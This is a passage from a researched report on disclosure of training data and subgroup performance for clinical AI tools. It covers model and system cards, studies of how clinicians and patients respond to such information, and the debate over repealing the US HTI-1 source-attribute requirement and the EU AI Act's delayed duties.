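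A hospital can ask the manufacturer for the subgroup results before it signs a contract, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, rather than rely on the public summary. If the manufacturer refuses or doesn't have the results, the hospital should treat the device as untested on those groups. Patients and outside researchers lack this bargaining power, so the public record matters more to them.

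### Documents for hospital software

Many prediction models in hospitals come with the health-record software and do not appear on the FDA's list. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) examined Epic's documents for 12 of its most widely used models. They broke 15 reporting guidelines into 220 items and checked each document for every item.

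The median document covered 39% of the 220 items, but no single guideline includes all of them. The median was 54% when documents were measured against one guideline at a time. Nearly all the documents defined the outcome and gave the AUC. Half or fewer gave results by age, sex or race, and coverage was weakest for missing data, external validation and monitoring after release.

A hospital could in principle have used a document defining the outcome to spot the kind of fault that made Epic's first sepsis model much less accurate than advertised. But someone would have had to realize that basing the definition on billing codes was a problem. The study is now mainly of historical interest because a US federal rule later required developers of certified health-record software to supply specific information about their predictive tools.

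### Cards for general-purpose models

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, which encourages developers to add a model card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 of these cards in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. About three-quarters had a section on training, but fewer than one in five had a section on limitations, and a similar share had one on evaluation. A completed training section may contain only technical settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Chae and colleagues later found vague safety warnings in the most popular models' cards, which suggests that a limitations section may not be informative either.

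The leading AI companies publish much longer documents, often called system cards, but these have contained little about the people represented in the training data. In 2025, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 listed broad types of sources, including public web pages, data from other companies, and material from users and paid workers. Neither card broke down the people represented by age, sex, ethnicity or country.

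This matters for health because people use these models for medical advice. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The GPT-5 system card included scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations about health that OpenAI developed with 262 doctors. The card did not break these scores down by the patient's sex or ethnicity, so a reader could not tell whether the advice was equally good for men and women.

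*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 for openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may be due to the 2025 edition adding new questions and assessing some companies for the first time.

A complete demographic table may be impossible to compile for a model trained on web pages. Nobody knows the age or sex of everyone who wrote them, and a page about heart attacks may describe thousands of patients without saying who they were. Companies could still report the languages and types of medical source they used, and test the model on otherwise identical questions about patients of different ages, sexes and ethnicities.

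Models trained on medical records are easier to document. Google's 2025 card for MedGemma, an open-weight medical model, listed the public image collections in its training data and briefly described the private ones, including skin photographs from Colombia and Australia. The card did not give total counts by age, sex or ethnicity. A hospital could look up the public collections to learn more about their patients, but it could not compile those counts for the private collections.

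### Automatic card writing

Because developers leave so many sections of model cards blank, researchers have tried using software to fill them in. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu et al., 2024) describes CardGen, a system that searches a model's research paper and code page for passages relevant to each question on a card, then uses a language model to write an answer from them. The researchers also collected about 4,800 existing model cards for comparison and reported that CardGen's cards were more complete and objective than the human-written ones.

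Using a language model to compile documentation can save work when the facts are scattered across several documents, but it cannot help when nobody recorded them. If a paper describes 10,000 patients without giving their sex, the correct entry is "not reported", but a language model may write a plausible claim, such as that the data came from a diverse group of patients. That would be worse than a blank because readers would have no reason to ask further questions.

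Hugging Face's training software, a simpler tool, avoids this risk. It can produce a draft card that lists the technical settings and overall test scores it already has, with "More information needed" under intended uses, limitations and training data. Developers often publish the draft without completing it, but readers can at least see what is missing.

Software is most useful for calculating results from test records. In the fictional screening program, it could calculate the sensitivity and interval for group B, update both with every new version, and block publication of any card with no subgroup results. But it could not assign a group to the 600 test patients who had none recorded. It also could not be used to detect that patients in B were less likely to have had a scan unless the records showed who had been scanned.

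Using language models to write documentation could also make future reviews less reliable. If every developer filled in blank sections this way, a reviewer who checked only whether each section contained text would record a great improvement, even if no developer had tested any more patients. To avoid this, reviewers would need to look for specific facts, such as the number of women with the disease in the test data, and check a sample against the original records. Developers who leave the writing to software may also miss a shortage of women in their data while there is still time to recruit more.

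## Whether readers use the documentation

Disclosure prevents harm only if someone opens the model card, understands it and makes a different decision as a result. The US government has claimed that nobody opened the model cards for hospital software, although others dispute this, citing a California inquiry and an industry survey. Clinicians say they want to know whose data a model was trained on. But in one of the most direct tests, giving doctors these details did not significantly change their confidence or their choice of treatment.

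### What clinicians and patients ask for

For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, researchers at Maastricht University interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. Most of them thought clinicians should be able to compare their patient with the training population. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on cancer patients at stage N1 would suit a patient at stage N2, whose cancer has spread further into the lymph nodes. Another wanted to know about exclusions, such as pregnant women or people with a body mass index over 30, because doctors lose sight of these exclusions in daily practice.

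The clinicians also asked for the total number of patients, which they took as a sign of reliability. But a model developed with many patients' records can still work less well for some groups. DeepMind used the records of more than 700,000 patients for its kidney-injury model, which predicted a smaller share of episodes in women than in men.

The researchers filled in a model card, a Model Facts label and a TRIPOD+AI checklist for the same model and asked participants for comments. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of the Model Facts label most. But the label lacked the number of patients, the exclusion criteria and the balance between types of patient, all of which the checklist covered. Participants considered none of the three formats sufficient alone. The ranking is tentative, because everyone saw the formats in the same order and the layouts differed.

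The AI experts complained that developers often fill in the limitations section too vaguely. One reason is that a developer with little clinical background may not know which weaknesses matter. As an example of how serious the consequences can be, the Dutch researchers cite a program that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed treatment. Doctors instead used it to choose the initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations.

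Doctors in general may be less interested in training data than the participants were. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, and all eight worked at academic or specialist hospitals. Many said that they or their colleagues wouldn't have time to read about a model.

Patients ask for some of the same things. In interviews for *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025), they valued information about accuracy, limitations and regulatory approval. Some expected their clinician to explain the label. Some said the screen listing limitations would prompt them to ask questions, which would be useful if the clinician could answer them.

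### What makes patients trust a device

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic tested which facts on a label affect patients' trust. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) describes two online experiments with 340 US patients. The labels were for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots.

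In the first experiment, each participant saw 16 pairs of labels. For each pair, they chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight items, which let the researchers estimate how much each item raised the chance that a participant would choose a device. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Information on the label | Trust | Willingness to use |
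|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High instead of low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by a clinician | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Added value over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Opt-in instead of opt-out data sharing | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Endorsement by experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | 0.1 | 0.7 |

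The gains for safety checks were not statistically significant.

The researchers used external validation to represent an item called "generalizability and limitations". No label told participants that the developers had left out people like them, so the 2.8-point gain does not measure how patients would react to such a disclosure. The researchers suspect that the difference between internal and external validation was too abstract. Phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may also have reassured participants about either kind of test. A plainer statement, such as "nobody has tested this watch on people over 75", might have had more effect.

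Regulatory approval raised trust more than high accuracy did. This is worrying because most public summaries of authorized AI devices in the United States give no subgroup results. Approval could therefore lead a patient from an untested group to trust a device without any public evidence that it works for people like them. In the second experiment, where participants rated four labels one at a time, approval also made them less inclined to seek a second opinion.

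In about 84% of the ratings in that experiment, participants agreed that the label was easy to understand, but the survey did not test whether they had understood it. Participants were also unusually well educated, with 78% holding at least a bachelor's degree. In the first experiment, high accuracy raised willingness to use the device by 21.4 points among people with high health literacy but only 7.7 points among those with low health literacy. Accuracy figures may therefore have little effect on patients who find health information hard to read.

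### Telling users about the training data

In 2021 Anik and Bunt studied explanations that describe a system's training data to its users. According to *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), these explanations cover how developers collected and labeled the data, its breakdown by gender, race, age and country, what uses they recommend, and what problems the data might have. Datasheets contain much of the same information but are written for developers. Such work was rare. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey written in 2022, lists dozens of experiments on explaining AI but only one that gave users a full account of the training data.

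Disclosing problems in the data can increase trust. *EXMOS* (2024) reports that users had more confidence in a system's predictions when it displayed the flaws in its training data. These users could also correct the flaws, so their extra confidence may have been justified. A doctor who reads that a purchased program had few older patients in its training data cannot add the missing data. If the disclosure still makes the doctor trust the program more, older patients could be at greater risk.

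Details of the training data can also affect how people judge a gap between groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary program that predicts cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B. In one example, a model trained only on A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for A. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

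- 88% accuracy for both groups;
- 83% for both groups;
- 88% for A and 78% for B.

When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants on average rated the system that kept the gap as the fairest, even though the first system would have been better for B and no worse for A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original accuracies as a reference point.

The amount of data seemed to affect how strongly participants held this view. When the group with higher accuracy also had 3 or 20 times as much data, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When that group had less data, the system that kept the gap scored significantly higher in three of four comparisons. Participants may have reasoned that if a model is more accurate for a group despite having less data on it, the task must be easier for that group.

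This supports publishing training counts beside subgroup results, because a reader who sees only 88% and 78% might assume that cancer is harder to predict in B. But the evidence is weak. Most participants had a technical background, and only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey remained in the sample. Also, a significant result in one condition but not in the other does not prove that the two conditions differ.

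### Decisions with a biased model

What people say they find useful may not match what they do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Showing the doctors an AI system's suggested doses shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 milliliters an hour. Adding an explanation did not substantially change the shift, which averaged 85. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the suggestions. The Dutch clinicians' requests for training data might likewise be a poor guide to how they would use it.

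The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues that measured decisions directly. They randomized 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and were 73.0% accurate without AI.

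Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

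| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model reduced accuracy to about 62%. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped at all. Yet they did reveal the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density, for patients over 80.

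The experiment tested heatmaps, not model cards, so it does not show that a written warning would fail. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, realize that bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age instead of signs of pneumonia. A card could state that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80 and tell the clinician to ignore its score for those patients.

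The experiment shows how much harm a biased model can do when clinicians have no usable warning. It also shows that information can be enough to reveal a fault without helping anyone notice it. A model card that gives only a group's share of the training population has the same weakness.

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) concludes that incorrect AI recommendations substantially reduce clinicians' performance, and that clinicians often cannot distinguish them from correct ones. Nagendran and colleagues cite a test of 50 general practitioners, only 10% of whom rejected an AI system's wrong advice about a skin problem.

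General training does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those who received error-free suggestions. These doctors presumably knew that AI makes mistakes, but they had no warning about the particular cases. A card that says only "use clinical judgment" does not provide that warning.

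Doctors may also assume that an AI system has been validated when they aren't told otherwise. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. The researchers hadn't told them whether the system had been validated, and think the physicians probably assumed it had. This is another reason for a card to name the groups on which a system hasn't been tested.

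### Direct tests of disclosure

Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, came close to testing a model card directly. They gave 420 US family and internal medicine physicians an imaginary case in which a program called MedAssist advised on treating a 33-year-old woman. Some read five sentences on how the hospital used the program and which patient records it drew on. Others read ten, which also covered where the developers had trained it, what data they had used and its AUC.

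The extra information did not significantly change the physicians' confidence, whether they thought the program had improved care, or whether they chose to treat or refer the patient. Their agreement with the statement "I am confident in this decision" was 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

This result is discouraging for model cards, but it does not settle the question. The extra sentences described the program but added no warning about any group on which it failed, so the physicians had no obvious reason to change their decision. Average confidence is also a poor measure of whether disclosure works. A useful card should raise a doctor's confidence when the patient resembles the training population and lower it when the patient doesn't, and these effects could cancel out. The physicians were also only about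 4% of the 10,000 the researchers had sampled.

Patients reacted differently in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. A slightly more detailed description of a program made them more comfortable with it and more confident in it. That helps a hospital that wants patients to accept a program, but greater confidence protects patients only if the program works for them.

A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six imaginary cases with advice from ChatGPT. In three of the cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each piece of advice, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three other language models supplied the ratings. This half scored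 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

A model card could supply the overall accuracy figure but not the rating for each case. The trial tested both together, so it does not show whether the overall figure helped by itself. Hospital software could use a card's subgroup results to display a warning when a patient belongs to a group for which the model is less accurate.

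The format of information matters too, and the one readers prefer may not be the safest. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The Dutch participants liked the TRIPOD+AI checklist partly because it resembled a journal article, but that does not mean it would improve their decisions.

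### Clinicians, committees and software limits

Adding more on-screen warnings also carries risks. The Dutch clinicians feared that colleagues would ignore pop-ups and forget disclaimers. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which physicians overrode more than 90% of alerts in decision-support software. Doctors would probably also ignore a warning that appears for every patient, so developers should reserve warnings for cases where the doctor needs to do something different.

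The AI experts in the Dutch interviews thought it safest for the software to give no predictions for patients outside its intended population. Clinicians disagreed about this, and one argued that age limits are too crude because some people in their sixties function like people over 80. That is a fair objection to a rigid cut-off, but a doctor's impression of a patient's fitness cannot show whether a model works for patients missing from its training data.

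A hospital committee can use a card to make a decision for all its patients, but evidence from readers in comparable roles is limited. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system with a longer report. Compliance experts gave the card a usability score of 69 and the report 58, and the card also did better with developers and ordinary people. Some participants found it too simple for complex decisions. The study tested individual readers, so it does not show how a hospital committee would weigh a card against price, staff time and the supplier's assurances.

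The screening program shows how much a committee's decision could matter. In its test, the program missed 20 of the 50 cases in group B. Suppose a scan would find every case the program missed. If one doctor in ten read the card and ordered a scan after every negative result in B, about 18 of those 20 cases would still go undetected. If the committee made the scan automatic, the only undetected cases would be among patients whose group the hospital had not recorded. But the hospital would then have to scan most people in B, so the committee might reasonably decide not to buy the program.

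None of these experiments measured harm to patients. They used written cases, labels for imaginary devices or questionnaires, so they cannot show whether a model card prevents missed diagnoses or deaths. A trial that could show this would have to be large. Suppose a warning on the screening program's card led doctors to catch half of the cases the program misses in group B, reducing the share missed from 40% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 82 cases from group B with the warning and 82 without it. If 10% of people have the disease and 5% belong to group B, researchers would have to screen about 33,000 people.

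## The case for and against a legal duty to disclose

Since January 2025, US law has required companies that sell certified health-record software to tell hospitals what data their predictive tools were trained on. The government has repealed the requirement, effective December 28, 2026, partly because it found no public evidence that anyone had used the information. The European Union has passed broader duties but postponed them. Most of the practical evidence on whether a legal duty works therefore comes from the US rule and the argument over ending it.

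### What the US rule required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification program for health-record software. Developers can choose whether to join, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. According to the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had certified software in 2021.

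ONC released its HTI-1 rule in December 2023. The published version, ONC (2024), revised the certification requirements for "decision support interventions" (software that helps clinicians make decisions). ONC originally proposed 14 source attributes, but the final rule required 31, in nine categories (Mondaq, *ONC steps into AI regulation*). Developers had to supply these attributes for the predictive tools in their own software, such as sepsis alerts.

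| Category | Number of items | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built and funded the tool, and what its output represents |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients, users and role in decisions |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses and populations to avoid, known risks and limitations |
| Development data | 4 | Who was included or excluded, demographic representativeness, relevance to the place of use |
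| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool, where and on whom |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often the developer checks the tool, and results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

A developer with no external validation to report could comply by stating that the information was not available. That is still useful, because a hospital can act on a gap it knows about. But the rule let developers choose their own measures of fairness and did not require them to report how many patients in each group had the disease. A developer could probably have complied with entries almost as vague as those in the weak record for the fictional screening program.

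Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health-needs algorithm that actually predicted spending, and an honest description of its output would have revealed this. The rule would have helped less with Epic's first sepsis model, because no source attribute explicitly covered how developers defined the outcome in their training data.

The rule was also narrow. If a hospital bought a tool from another company and connected it to its records system, the developer of that system only had to provide a place to enter the source attributes. Developers had to show the information to their customers, not to the public.

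### The repeal

ONC proposed the repeal on December 29, 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect. The proposal was part of a larger rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version of October 26, 2026 removes 14 and revises seven. ONC kept some of the criteria it had planned to drop, including privacy and security requirements, but still removed the source attributes and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

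The final rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. When the rule takes effect, the source attributes will have been mandatory for just under two years.

ONC said the repeal would comply with a January 2025 presidential order, which told agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's AI order. The California Department of Justice (2026) objected that courts do not let an agency justify a rule simply by citing a presidential order. The case for repeal therefore depends on ONC's practical reasons.

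### Whether anyone used the information

ONC's main reason was that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes. It said it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed these attributes. It also did not know of any hospital that had dropped a deficient model, or tested a model on local data, because of the requirement.

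The statement about clinicians came from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to comply, but it is plausible. The clinicians interviewed in the Netherlands also expected that they or their colleagues would have no time to read about a model.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) replied that ONC had focused on the wrong readers. Health systems mainly use such information when a committee evaluates a product, and they request model cards from health-record companies and other developers. AMIA added that its physician members would distrust a tool if they could not check how its developers had trained it, even if they would seldom do so.

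This reply answers only part of ONC's argument. ONC had also said it was wrong to assume that source attributes would help organizations decide whether to adopt a tool, so its opponents needed evidence that committees had used the attributes. The California Department of Justice offered two kinds.

In August 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial software. Many hospitals reported relying on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors built their models, and said that vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from their data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias.

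The inquiry is good evidence that hospitals lacked information. But it began more than two years before developers had to provide the source attributes, so it reveals little about whether hospitals used them. Bonta's letter doesn't give the number of hospitals that reported each problem. Hospitals answering a law enforcement agency also have a reason to say that they depended on the vendor.

The other evidence was a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI. More than 150 members from health systems, technology companies, universities and professional services responded, and about 90% rated transparency as important. Members of an organization that promotes model cards are likely to say this, and their ratings don't show whether they read the cards.

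Later in 2025 the coalition introduced its card at 36 health systems, according to the California Department of Justice. That is better evidence of demand, because it involved more than answering a survey. Opponents of regulation can also cite it, since it suggests some hospitals can get this information without a federal rule.

### The missing savings

When ONC issued HTI-1, it estimated that better information could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis treatment alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models. In December 2025, it said it had found no published research showing that the source attributes had improved hospitals' evaluation or use of AI, and concluded that the benefits were not appearing.

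One year is too short to judge a ten-year estimate, and research on hospital software is slow. The main independent tests of Epic's two sepsis models appeared three and four years after Epic released them. Even if the source attributes had changed what hospitals bought in early 2025, researchers might not have published the results by the end of that year.

The original estimate of $3 billion in savings was also weak evidence for the rule, because it assumed that hospitals with more information would choose better models. Experiments on doctors and patients give little reason to assume this. The failure of those savings to appear within a year is therefore only weak evidence against the rule.

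### Competitors outside the program

Certified developers complained that other companies sold similar AI tools to hospitals without having to document them. If one company discloses that its tool misses 40% of cases in one patient group and a competitor discloses nothing, a careless hospital might choose the competitor's tool.

The California Department of Justice replied that ONC should not lower its requirements to match the least regulated companies. Nearly all US hospitals use certified software, so a rule limited to that software still covers many widely used models. A common list of questions can also help hospitals deal with suppliers the rule doesn't cover, because a hospital has reason to be suspicious of a company that refuses to answer questions its competitors have answered.

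ONC could not remove the unfairness by extending its rule, because its authority covers only developers who seek certification. Congress, however, could write a rule that applied to every supplier. The complaint is therefore a better argument for a broader duty than for no duty.

### Burden and innovation

Finally, ONC argued that documentation takes money that developers could spend on better products. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adds that lower barriers to certification should bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. The concern about cost is reasonable for small companies, which have fewer customers over whom to spread a fixed cost.

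The published savings do not show how large that cost is. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports a total saving of $1.55 billion. That figure is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, and it covers all the changes in HTI-5, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

AMIA pointed out that developers had already done the work to comply, so repeal could save only the cost of updating the information. The California Department of Justice said the repeal would shift work to hospitals, which need the same information to comply with other laws. It also argued that transparency can encourage innovation, because hospitals buy more AI when they have reason to trust it.

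Whether repeal saves work overall depends on how many hospitals want the information. Suppose a developer needs 500 hours to document a model that 100 hospitals use, and each hospital would otherwise need 20 hours to get the same facts by negotiation. If all 100 hospitals want the facts, negotiation takes 2,000 hours, so a compulsory published record saves 1,500. If only ten do, negotiation takes 200 hours, and the compulsory record adds 300. Judging the burden therefore requires knowing who used the source attributes, which remains unsettled.

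Some critics of the repeal wanted to replace the old requirement with a better one. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed that developers publish source attributes in machine-readable form, with a record for each version, so that hospitals, insurers and accreditors could check them continuously. AMIA suggested central or public collections of model cards. Either system could also count how often people looked up a card, which would have provided data to answer ONC's main objection.

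### How commenters divided and how ONC answered

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on HTI-5 as a whole, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association and the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange, which works on health data exchange, opposed changing the decision-support requirements. The Medical Group Management Association warned that medical practices would have to assess vendors' AI tools on their own and take on risk that should not be theirs. All three supported ONC's broader aim of simplifying certification.

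The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that sell electronic health record software, by contrast welcomed the final rule in general terms and said that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the final rule, reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the source attributes. Some argued, as AMIA had, that the real readers of this information were governance, procurement and safety teams. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but removed the requirement, arguing that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

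The first part of that answer does not address the objection, because a committee reads a card before anyone uses the tool in care. Still, a majority of comments does not prove that the requirement was worth its cost. Developers paid to produce the information that hospitals received, and most buyers would want to keep a benefit that someone else pays for, even if they rarely used it.

### What two years of the rule can show

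Developers produced certified products that met the rule, so compliance was possible. But there is no well-known case of a hospital rejecting a model because of its source attributes, which is mild evidence against the rule having had a large, rapid effect. If many hospitals had dropped bad models, somebody would probably have publicized an example.

It is only mild evidence, because hospitals seldom publish their reasons for not buying something. Developers showed the attributes inside private software, and a committee might have read them in a document from a salesperson, neither of which would leave a public record. AMIA asked ONC how it had looked for evidence, whether by literature review or another method, and whether it had monitored the effects of the requirement.

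The two years also cannot show whether the information was any good. A committee that opened a card and found only that the training data were "diverse" would have had no reason to open another. Low use could therefore mean that hospitals do not want such information or that developers gave them too little of it.

Researchers could have used the exemption that developers complained about to test whether disclosure affected hospitals' decisions. Many hospitals bought some tools from certified developers and others from companies outside the program. Researchers could have compared how often committees rejected, restricted or locally tested the two kinds of tool, before and after January 2025. If the source attributes had raised the rejection rate from 10% to 20%, researchers would have needed about 200 decisions on each kind of tool for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Now that the requirement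 is gone, they can make this comparison only from old records.

### What remains in US law

ONC said that the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule could deal with unsafe algorithms, but both leave gaps. The FDA reviews only software that counts as a medical device, which excludes many prediction tools in health records, and AMIA says that 2026 FDA guidance narrowed the agency's oversight further. The public summaries for devices the FDA does review usually lack subgroup results.

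The nondiscrimination rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It prohibits health care providers that receive federal money from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about care. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool that does.

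These duties apply to the hospital, not the company that built the tool. A hospital may not know what inputs a tool uses, and the source attributes were an easy way to find out. When the health department issued the rule in 2024, it said it might consider what the developer had told the hospital when judging whether the hospital's efforts were reasonable. A hospital that receives less information may therefore be held responsible for less, although its patients are no safer.

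A hospital's duty to search for risky tools also depends on the tools' inputs, but a model can fail a group without using group membership as an input. The health-needs algorithm, for example, did not use race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, though the hospital would have no specific duty to identify it.

State law fills some of the gaps. The California Department of Justice has warned that a hospital could break state law by using past insurance claims to decide who gets extra services, if this disadvantages patients who previously had poor access to care. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with a health AI company over product claims the state considered false. Laws against deception work best when a company has made a specific statement that proves false. Mandatory documentation puts specific statements on record, so repealing the requirement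 may also make deception harder to prove.

Hospitals can still demand the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 source attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. A large hospital system can insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than HTI-1 because it regulates the training data as well as the documents that describe the data. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include the face identification systems that police use and medical software that needs an independent assessment before sale. Most software for diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. Cars remain under separate vehicle rules.

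| Provision | What the provider must do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible; look for biases and gaps | Nobody directly |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Document the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data, how people labeled them, and accuracy for specific groups | Regulators and independent assessors |
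| Article 13 | Give instructions covering accuracy, known risks and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups and information about the training data | The organization using the system |

Article 10 could help patients even if nobody reads a model card. If the developers of the screening program found few cases from group B in their data, they would have to argue that the data were representative enough for the program's purpose, or collect more, before selling it. Reporting the shortage would not be enough. But the Act does not define "sufficiently representative", and equal representation does not guarantee equal accuracy.

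Article 13 is closer to the US source attributes, and the words "when appropriate" give providers a way to leave out subgroup results. A regulator reading the technical documentation could see figures for group B that the hospital never receives. Patients and outside researchers have no general right to see either document.

These duties do not yet apply. They were originally due to start on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as police face identification, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The European Commission has also proposed that the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would bring their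 treatment closer to that of cars. Europe therefore cannot yet provide evidence on whether compulsory documentation changes what hospitals buy or how patients fare.

### Trade secrecy

Companies have a serious reason to keep their training data private. Collecting medical records and paying specialists to label them is expensive, and a detailed account of the sources could help a competitor assemble a similar dataset. Disclosure might also discourage investment that patients need. A company that spends heavily to find patients from a neglected group gains an advantage over its rivals, and it may be less willing to spend the money if it must reveal to those rivals where it found the patients.

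This argument justifies withholding some facts, but not the ones buyers need most. Knowing how many women in the test data had the disease, and in what share of them the model detected it, would hardly help a competitor. A developer could describe a hospital by region, type and size instead of by name, and could keep the model's code, its numerical settings and the individual records private.

A poor result for one group is also commercially sensitive, but for a different reason. Hospitals would act on it, and the company might lose sales. Keeping such results secret defeats the purpose of documentation.

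### Disclosure to regulators alone

A company could instead give full details to a regulator in confidence. A regulator can employ specialists, demand the original test results, compare competing products and block the sale of a bad one. It can also examine figures for very small groups without publishing anything that might identify a patient. A competent review is probably worth more than any document to someone who will never read a model card.

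However, a regulator usually makes one decision for all hospitals, while the right decision can differ between them. A regulator might reasonably approve the screening program for its overall sensitivity of 90.4%, even though the program would miss far more cases at a hospital with many patients from group B. Only someone who has the subgroup results and knows the hospital's patients could predict those extra misses.

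Confidential review also prevents outsiders from noticing what the regulator missed. University researchers, not regulators, exposed the faults in Epic's first sepsis model and the health-needs algorithm. And the FDA does not review many US hospital tools, so no regulator would receive the information about them.

### Local testing instead of disclosure

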